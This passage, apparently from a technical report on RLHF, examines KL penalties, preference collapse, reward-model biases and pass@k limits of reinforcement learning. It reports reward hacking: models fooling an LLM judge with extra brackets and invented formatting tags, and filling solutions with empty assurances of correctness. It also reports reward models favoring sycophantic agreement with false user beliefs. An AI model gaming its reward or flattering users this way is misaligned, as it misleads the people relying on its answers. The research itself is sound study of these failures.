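The equivalence with a smaller β holds only for the optimum. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained summarizers on one reward model and judged them with a stronger "gold" one. These are the shares of comparisons that each model won against a reference summary:

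| Model | Before reward training | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B parameters | 18% | 62% | 78% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 26% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 16% | 54% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 28% | 83% | 82% |

For the smaller Pythia model, resets did better than any fixed β. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that long training between resets moves the policy to regions where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. On a second task, general instruction following, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two.

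*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to reset, which is that training can lose good answers that the prior had. In the simplest form of gradient training, the push on each answer is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 10% and a reward of 1, a decent answer has 80% and 0.9, and a bad one has 10% and 0. The average reward is 0.82, so the push is 0.018 on the best answer and 0.064 on the decent one. The decent answer's probability grows so fast that the best answer's probability falls at first.

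Huang and colleagues construct a case where the base model finds the best answer at least once in six tries, but training makes that answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. They call this coverage collapse. A fixed penalty doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy starts to counteract the loss only after most of the coverage is gone. Resetting the reference model frequently allows a strong penalty in each round. Each round then comes close to its exact optimum, which never makes the highest-reward answer less likely. The proof shows that coverage collapse can happen, but not how often it does in real models.

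### Recipes without a penalty

Many reasoning recipes now omit the penalty, including DAPO, a widely copied method from 2025, and, according to Ackermann and colleagues, those of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo. The usual argument is that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, and that a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward.

Liu and colleagues think this argument applies mainly to base models. Their own model could already reason coherently, and its outputs quickly lost variety without a penalty. A β of 0.0001 slowed this loss, as did DAPO's looser limits on each update. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also reports that training collapsed easily without a penalty and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. It suggests the cause may be specific to its spatial problems.

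A penalty coefficient of β = 0.0001 can stabilize training, but it offers almost no protection against rare behavior, because a divergence of 100 nats subtracts only 0.01 from the reward. An auditor should treat such a run as nearly unpenalized, though the model can still inherit flaws from its starting point.

### Preference collapse

A penalty can also distort the result of training when the reward is exactly right. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and the reward model has learned this split perfectly, but the reference gives answer 1 only 10% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the rewards differ by log(0.6/0.4), so at β = 1 the optimum multiplies the odds of answer 1 by 1.5. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:6, so the model gives the answer most people prefer only 14% of the time.

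*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this distortion and uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference never gives the preferred answer. The paper also shows that other common divergences don't remove the bias.

Lowering β doesn't solve the problem. At β = 0.156, answer 1 reaches 60%. But on another prompt where opinion is also split 60 to 40 and the reference gives both answers equally often, the same β raises answer 1 to 93%. At β = 0.05, answer 1 gets more than 99% on both prompts, and the minority view almost disappears.

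Xiao and colleagues propose a matching regularizer, which drops the reference model and subtracts log π(y) from the reward. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the 60 to 40 split. But this policy would also spread probability over endless meaningless strings, so their practical version uses the regularizer only where the reference model's probability is at least a threshold α and keeps the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere.

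They measured success by taking two responses per prompt and computing the divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (29%). For the smaller OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68 (41%), but Llama improved by only 13% at that β. Llama's 1.57 is still far from a match, since a model that always gives the same one of two equally popular answers has a divergence of 0.69.

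The method had drawbacks. In the Llama run at β = 1, average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, close to an apparent limit of 256. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is token by token, rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and it reached 10.7 with a lower threshold. The outputs also became less varied by the paper's measure, although the regularizer is supposed to encourage variety. One possible reason is that the proof concerns whole responses, while the thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5 make sense only for single tokens, since hardly any full response has a probability of 10%.

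### Should a model reproduce the split?

The choice of reference model and penalty depends on what the language model is for. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. If the chain uses a model to simulate its customers, it needs to know what share of them prefers each dish, and a model that always names the majority's favorite is useless for this. They cite earlier findings that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

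The case is weaker for an assistant that gives each user one answer. If users' tastes match the labelers', always giving answer 1 satisfies 60% of users, while a model that reproduces the labelers' split satisfies 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The KL-tuned model in the example satisfies 43%. On a contested question, a single answer that explains both views may be better than any of these.

Some splits also come from careless labeling rather than differences in taste, and a model that matches the labelers will reproduce their mistakes at the same rate. The model's split also depends on how many ways each answer can be worded. If answer 2 has three equally good phrasings, each losing 60 to 40 to answer 1, then exp(r) gives answer 1 a weight of 1.5 against a combined 3 for the phrasings of answer 2. Answer 1 falls from 60% to 33%, even though the labelers' preferences are the same.

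### A reward that favors agreement

The case against copying labelers is clearest for questions of fact. Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement with a user's false belief. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

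They then tested whether this tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They sorted the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N sampling to ordinary responses from an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with false beliefs more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less often on the others.

This is good evidence for the direction of change, especially since they had measured the tilt on responses from a different model. It is weaker evidence for the size of the change under a KL penalty, because best-of-N has no β and the 128 scored responses were written to instructions. A model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with false beliefs more often than its supervised predecessor, but this compares only one pair of models.

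Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop amplification. On prompts with a false belief, it subtracts λ from the reward of every agreeing response. In this report's notation:

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the prior's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. Suppose the prior agrees 30% of the time, agreeing responses score 1 and corrections score 0.5. At β = 0.25, ordinary training raises agreement to 76%. The formula gives λ = 0.5, which cancels the advantage and returns agreement to 30%. If half the agreeing responses scored 2 and the other half 0, their average score would still be 1, but λ would have to be 1.33, because the highest scores dominate m₁.

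The corrected policy is the closest in KL to the ordinary optimum among all policies that agree no more often than the prior. It does not reduce the 30% that the model inherits. Training it also requires a detector of agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a false belief through selective framing.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Nobody has shown that the minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of reward training than a cruder penalty does.

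### What the penalty buys in true reward

In their 2022 study of overoptimization, Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested a KL penalty. The penalty let a policy get a higher score from the imperfect reward model at a given divergence, but it did not improve the gold score at that divergence. It worked much like stopping training early, though they warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

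Ackermann and colleagues' newer results are more favorable to the penalty when the reward is easy to exploit. In their instruction-following experiments, the penalty helped even though they stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. Trained with the penalty, a model with 3 billion parameters won 53% of comparisons, versus 44% without it. Two smaller models also did better with the penalty.

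They also trained models on grade-school mathematics, using either a program that checked the answer or a small language model as judge. The judge could see the correct answer. The table shows the models' true accuracy:

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3% | 52% | 44% | 56% |
| Program | 1.5B | 38% | 73% | 72% | 76% |
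| Language model judge | 0.5B | 3% | 21% | 24% | 41% |
| Language model judge | 1.5B | 38% | 2% | 56% | 68% |

When the program did the grading, the penalty reduced accuracy or made little difference. When the judge did the grading, the penalty prevented a severe failure in the larger model. Without the penalty, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The smaller model's true accuracy peaked early in training, so stopping sooner would have avoided part of the damage. Each result for the larger model comes from a single run.

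Gradient regularization, in the last column, is an alternative to a KL penalty. It penalizes the squared size of the reward gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. Because it has no reference model, it doesn't pull the policy back towards the prior's mistakes, but it doesn't preserve the prior's good behavior either. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favor a broad region where the reward is wrong.

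### Strong, weak or no penalty

A strong penalty is most justified when the reward is a learned model or a judge, and when the prior captures qualities such as tact or caution better than the reward does. Only a strong penalty limits rare, harmful acts that nobody thought to score, although even 1 nat of divergence leaves considerable room for them. However, the model also keeps more of the prior's common flaws and may rarely give answers that most people prefer.

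A weak penalty, or none, makes more sense when a program can check the result and the prior is often wrong. Shah and colleagues found that lower values of β gave higher scores on mathematics. But their tests, like Ackermann and colleagues' table, measured whether answers were right, not how often the model produced condescending asides, unsafe shortcuts or other habits that the grader doesn't score, so they can't show what a developer gives up by weakening the penalty. To find out, a developer can train the same model at two or three penalty weights and count a few known flaws in each version and in the reference.

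## Training the reward model when it shares the prior's flaws

Lowering the penalty weight β gives the reward more influence, but this removes a flaw only if the reward model scores it below the alternatives. If the reward model shares the prior's flaw, a weaker penalty leaves the flaw in place or makes it more common.

Reward models often share the prior's errors, for two reasons. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, often one from the same family as the prior, by replacing the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a score. They then train it on comparisons between responses that the prior wrote.

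### Learning from the prior's own responses

Labelers can compare only the responses they are shown. If 95% of a prior's answers have some flaw, about 90% of random pairs contain two flawed answers, and fewer than 10% pair a flawed answer with a sound one. A response with a prior probability of one in a million has about a 2% chance of appearing in 10,000 pairs, so the reward model usually has to extrapolate its value from other responses. The same problem arises in robotics when people compare only motions the robot has already made.

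The prior's responses can also cause a reward model to learn the wrong thing about what labelers want. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an early example. If a base model's answers are more often correct when they sound confident, the reward model will learn to favor confident-sounding answers, and training will reinforce them.

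Suppose 80% of the prior's confident answers and 40% of its hesitant ones are right. Suppose also that labelers always prefer a right answer to a wrong one and otherwise pick at random. A confident answer then beats a hesitant one 70% of the time. A reward model that can detect tone but not accuracy will score confident answers log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, higher. At β = 0.25, fine-tuning on this reward will raise the share of answers that sound confident from 50% to 97%, whether or not they are right. The labelers made no mistakes here, unlike raters who reward sycophancy because they like agreement.

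New comparisons collected during training may not correct the error. Casper and colleagues point out that behavior the reward scores too high becomes more common in new samples, while behavior it scores too low disappears. For example, once the model always sounds confident, labelers no longer see hesitant answers they could prefer.

### Values that come with the base model

The other source of shared errors is the language model that the reward model is built from. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built from Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built from Meta's Llama scored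 variants of "Freedom" highest.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pattern was general. They used the same ten models, four with a Gemma base and six with a Llama base, and 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from a dictionary that psychologists compiled for two dimensions of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words like "family" and "friendship".

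The Llama models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for "the worst thing". The effects were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). But the Llama models' ten top-scoring tokens still included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

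A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. For the best thing, the Llama models favored words about authority and fairness, while the Gemma models favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference in care words reversed for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect a preference for the words themselves.

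Christian and colleagues then looked for the source of this split between agency and communion. Small Gemma and Llama language models also showed it in the probabilities they gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. The researchers also compared instruction-tuned models from the two families in 21 pairings, with up to 27 billion parameters for Gemma and 70 billion for Llama. In every pairing, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

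The best evidence comes from an experiment that trained reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stabilized about a third of the way through training. The rest of the training did not close it.

The final gap shrank as the sample from a second dataset grew from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000. The choice of dataset made little difference. However, a reward model with a third base, Alibaba's Qwen, favored communion even more than Gemma's did. Its gap from the other two did not close at 100,000 comparisons, and it seemed to widen on the 77,000-comparison set.

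A clear gap remained between Llama and Gemma models trained with a different method, even after more than 630,000 comparisons. That method keeps the layer that predicts tokens and is designed to preserve the model's ability to write text. Preserving that ability may also preserve the model's values, but Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

These experiments were limited to prompts that asked for one-word answers, and the controlled runs covered only two dimensions of value and models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Those runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and full training might overwrite more of the base model. Nobody trained a policy on the resulting rewards, so the size of the effect on a chatbot is unknown. The results matter because two reward models trained on the same human choices should have learned the same values, not because ranking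 freedom above love is itself a flaw.

### When the reward favors what the prior finds likely

Suppose a reward model gives extra credit to text that the prior already finds likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write such a reward as the true value v plus a bias (this Zhang is not the one who studied GRPO's penalty):

r(y) = v(y) + α · log π0(y)

The number α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives π0(y) · exp(v(y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log π0(y)) / Z. The last exponential equals π0(y) raised to the power α/β, so:

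π*(y) = π0(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(v(y)/β) / Z

An unbiased reward preserves the prior's ratio between two equally good responses, while a biased one shifts it toward the more common response. If the prior's split is 60 to 40, α = β = 0.25 gives an exponent of 2 and a split of 69 to 31. At α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the split is 92 to 8.

The bias does more harm when the common answer is worse. Suppose the prior gives a bad habit 90% of the time and a better answer 10% of the time, and the better answer is truly worth one point more. The table shows how often the trained model gives the better answer:

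| Strength of bias α | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 40% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 7% | 4% |

In the last row, weakening the penalty makes the better answer rarer. The habit is nine times as likely under the prior, so the bias adds 0.5 · log 9, or 1.1 points, to its reward, which is more than the better answer's true lead of one point. Without the bias, the better answer becomes the more common one when β falls below 1/log 9, or 0.46. The bias lowers that threshold by α, so once α reaches 0.46, no positive β makes the better answer more common.

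Expanding the KL divergence shows why. The training objective becomes:

E[v] + (α + β) · E[log π0] + β · H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. The pull towards the prior has weight α + β, while the entropy bonus has weight only β. Lowering β can shrink the bonus towards zero, but the pull never falls below α.

### Evidence that rewards favor likely text

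*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this preference in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the response with the higher per-token likelihood under a base model. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. When a response's relative likelihood rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

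This is good evidence that people rate likely text higher, but it doesn't establish that they are wrong to do so. Helpfulness includes clarity and completeness, which a correctness rating may miss, and likely text may be clearer. A second test has this problem to a greater degree because it didn't control for quality. Across four preference datasets, one of them labeled by GPT-4, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs.

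The estimates also can't be used directly in the sharpening formula, because they are based on average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole response. For a 100-token response, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average corresponds to an α of 0.0057. At β = 0.1, this gives an exponent of 1.06, rather than the 6.7 that α = 0.57 would give. With β = 0.001, the exponent would be 6.7. The measured preference would therefore sharpen long answers only slightly under a moderate penalty, but it could have a large effect on short answers or when the penalty is weak.

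Christian and colleagues (2025) found that seven to ten of the ten reward models they tested, depending on the prompt, gave higher scores to words that are more frequent in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect was still significant in eight models for "the worst thing ever", five for "the greatest" and two for "the best". They suggest that the base model's token probabilities influence the reward, and leave open how this influence interacts with the KL penalty. If it adds a term of the form α · log π0 to the reward, the sharpening formula describes the interaction.

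An auditor can estimate α for a particular reward model by collecting pairs of responses that independent experts consider equally good, then regressing the difference in reward on the difference in total log π0. The slope is the estimate. If the slope is large, the developer should correct the reward before lowering β.

Developers who replace labelers with AI judges face a related bias. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that make the same mistakes as the judges, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

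Familiar wording doesn't fully explain why judge models favor their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares outputs that are equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, judges still favored their own, clearly in coding but barely in health questions.

Prompting may recover the variety that a biased reward suppresses. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a trained model for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes instead of one. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from ordinary prompting. The method requires no retraining, but it recovers the prior's range of answers, including any bad ones.

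### More comparisons

Larger datasets reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, so they are a reasonable first remedy for values inherited from the base model. More varied data also helps. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that training on two preference datasets together gave better average accuracy than training on either alone, for every base model tested. For some skills, the base model still mattered more than the data. In mathematics, reward models with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base beat others ten times as large.

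More comparisons from the same prior do not solve the confidence problem. A reward model trained on a million pairs instead of ten thousand would learn the same 0.85-point lead for confidence, only more precisely.

### Reward models on different bases

A developer could also build the reward model on a different base from the prior's so that their errors differ, though the errors will still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often give the same wrong answer. This happens more between models with the same developer or architecture, and also between models that are both accurate. Goel and colleagues likewise found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, so changing the base may become less helpful.

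Training can also be less effective when the reward model starts from a different model than the policy. *RewardBench 2* trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B, against 17 reward models at β = 0.05. Reward models that had started from a different model often failed to improve the policy, even when they scored well on the benchmark, and a smaller β did not help. These mismatched reward models came from Llama Instruct, which shares a base with Tulu, so the experiment did not test a reward model from an unrelated family. Benchmark accuracy was still a good guide to best-of-N performance, where the reward model only selects among finished responses. A developer could therefore use a reward model from another family for selection, even if it works poorly for training.

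Averaging several reward models cancels errors that point in different directions, but if every model favors likely text, so does the average. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and others whose members also differed in pretraining. Several of the exploits it examined persisted with both kinds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which cites this work, notes that ensembles still often help, especially when their members differ before reward training, but that shared errors remain.

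In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran a direct test on grade-school mathematics. The reward was the probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model judged itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result with true answers. In longer runs, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the model filled its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. Averaging the scores of judges from four model families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral) made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. A KL penalty might have delayed the collapse, but the training objective did not include one.

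### Information from outside the prior

Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they gave the judge the true answer for a small share of problems. With true answers for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable in long runs, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This is the most encouraging result for correcting a shared error, because so little outside information was enough. But each task had a single checkable answer, which nobody can supply for tact or good judgment.

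For those qualities, a developer can add responses that the prior would rarely produce. Casper and colleagues recommend diverse samples, adversarial samples, and samples the reward model is uncertain about. In the confidence example, the useful additions are pairs in which a hesitant answer is right and a confident one is wrong. For every 100 original pairs of confident and hesitant answers, adding 40 of these would give each tone 70 wins, and a reward model that scores answers only by tone would stop favoring confidence.

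The developer has to suspect the error before writing such pairs, and disagreement among reward models is a poor way to find it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites work by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which choosing samples by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random. One likely reason is that reward models that share an error don't disagree about it. People who write or correct responses can supply what the prior leaves out, though this costs more per example than having them choose between two of its answers.

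## Checking what the prior almost never does

Reward training starts from the prior and learns only from the responses it samples, so a behavior that the prior almost never produces can stay missing even when the reward is accurate and β is zero.

If a behavior has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A test of 1,000 samples has about a 1% chance of finding a behavior that has a one in 100,000 probability of appearing in each sample. Raising that chance to 50% takes about 69,000 samples, and raising it to 95% takes about 300,000.

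Training runs draw many samples in total but few for each problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2,000 mathematics problems for up to 450 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses to each. That makes at most about 460,000 responses, or 230 per problem. If the model's probabilities stayed as they were in the prior, a solution with a probability of one in 100 would have a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 230 responses. The chance would be 21% for a solution with a probability of one in 1,000, and 0.2% for one in 100,000.

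Failed attempts do not help if there is no success to compare them with. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that GRPO scores each response against the average of its group. If every response to a problem fails, every reward equals the average, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Any KL penalty still applies, so that problem can only move the model back towards the prior.

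### Staying close without a penalty

Even behavior that training samples tends to stay near the prior. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and the robot model OpenVLA on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, these models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while models that learned the same tasks by supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal of theirs.

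The amount of forgetting followed KL(π0‖π), measured on the new task. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Training on the model's own responses kept it close to π0. Imitating only the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, while a method that used other models' right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues measured abilities, not bad habits, but a habit that the reward ignores should survive for the same reason.

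They also prove that, under idealized conditions, training on a right-or-wrong reward ends at the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π0) among those that are always right. This policy gives right answers the same relative probabilities as the prior does.

Ordinary gradient training can be less faithful to the prior because it favors answers that are already common, as in Huang and colleagues' coverage collapse. Suppose a model gives one right answer 20% of the time, another right answer 2% and a wrong answer 78%. The policy closest to the prior that is always right gives the first answer 91% of the time and the second 9%. If training instead follows the plain gradient, with a separate adjustable score for each answer, the second answer falls to 0.6% by the time the model is right 99% of the time. That is below its 2% share in the prior, even though the reward did not penalize it.

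### Base models with many attempts

Mathematics and programming are good domains for studying behavior that the prior almost never produces, because a program can check the results with an answer key or unit tests. These checks are rarely wrong, so if a model does not learn to solve a problem, the cause is more likely to be the prior or the training process than the reward.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. These are their results for Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), trained with GRPO and no KL penalty:

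| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model far more reliable on a single attempt, but the base model solved more problems when both had 256 attempts at each. The same crossover appeared with other models and in programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

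The loss was small early in training. Six training algorithms gave pass@256 scores of 67.0% to 69.7% on the new problems, close to the base model's 69.1%. Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that an even weaker penalty slowed the loss of variety.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k, presumably because the text contained approaches that the base model rarely or never tried.

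Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits how well models trained this way can reason. Their data show that this training mostly made models more reliable on problems the base model could already sometimes solve, but pass@k cannot establish that limit.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises one to 100% and lowers the other to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 50%, but average pass@256 falls from 99% to 61%. The trained model can still solve the second problem, but it needs about 20 times as many attempts.

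Failures alone never prove that an ability is absent. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. That is 1.2% after 256 failures and 0.04% after 8,192.

Correct answers can also mislead, because the model may have guessed them. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution for five of six problems, so guessing explains little of the result.

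A model can have a low pass@k on a long task and still improve greatly with training. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and, under the prior, the model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, so a test of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain no successful attempt. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model will complete the proof 60% of the time.

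AI systems solved major open mathematical problems in 2026, so they can produce solutions that nobody had written down. Those results do not show how much pretraining, reward training or search each contributed.

### Problems gained and lost

An average can hide which problems a model gains and which it loses. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared results problem by problem for eight reward-trained models, with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. All eight lost more problems than they gained.

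One of them was a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model, trained for a long time with a KL penalty and reference resets. It gained 48 problems that the base model had not solved and lost 175 that it had. Both models solved another 2,388, and neither solved the remaining 793. These totals make the imbalance look worse than it is, because the base model solved three quarters of the problems, so more could be lost than gained. The trained model lost 6.8% of the problems the base model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had not.

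The results also varied widely by task. On a hard graph-coloring task, an earlier ProRL model succeeded on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for the base model, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, it raised single-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% of the problems while the base model solved 40%. On a few other tasks, it still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts tested.

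In a comparison on the same model and dataset, supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reward training with DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO was ahead with one attempt (41% versus 36%), but supervised fine-tuning was ahead with 256 (67% versus 55%). A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them may therefore prefer the model with the lower single-attempt score.

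Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that narrowing and expansion happen at different stages of training. In the first stage of their toy example, which resembles coverage collapse, a common good action becomes more likely while a rare better one does not. Once the good action dominates, its reward is close to the average. The better action scores above average when the agent happens to sample it, and gradually takes over.

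This is an argument for longer training, but the second stage requires the rare action to earn a higher reward than the common one. If a grader scores every right answer as 1, a rare right answer earns no more than a common one. The agent also has to keep sampling the rare action, and this is less likely if the first stage makes that action rarer.

Yao and colleagues then changed GRPO so that it learned only from responses that scored below their group's average. This lowers the probability of failures without reinforcing any particular success. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

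| Test and measure | Base model | GRPO | Below-average responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 6.4% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, pass@1 | 28.1% | 40.1% | 38.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, pass@256 | 100% | 90.6% | 100% |

MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge that the training data did not cover. The 20-point gain on AIME 2025 is only six problems, but narrowing appears from the table to depend partly on the algorithm. In this study, ordinary GRPO did not lower pass@256 on any of the three mathematics competitions, unlike in the longer runs of Yue and colleagues.

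### What the reward adds

One explanation of these results is that reward training only sharpens the prior, making its most likely responses even more likely. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested this by using the same reinforcement learning method with two rewards, one for correct answers and one equal to the response's log-probability under the base model.

They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When rewarded for correctness, Qwen2.5 (3B) ended at 67% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. When rewarded for likelihood, it scored 64% if training stopped early, but fell to 20% by the end. The likeliest responses tend to be short, so training for likelihood eventually favored answers that were too short to be useful. On harder competition problems, the correctness reward consistently beat every form of sharpening.

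The information in the reward therefore matters, at least on hard problems. But the scores are for single attempts, so they do not show that training added solutions the prior lacked. Rewarding correctness can make right answers that were rare in the prior more common without creating new ones.

Reward training may also work by changing a small number of decisions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt success on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's.

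These substitutions made up about 4% of the tokens and raised success to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval: 77% to 109%). Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain on its own. When the untrained model's own first choices were used at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, success reached only 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's particular choices.

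The mixture also kept more variety. With 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. So it is possible to keep most of the accuracy gain while losing less variety, although this method has to run both models at every token.

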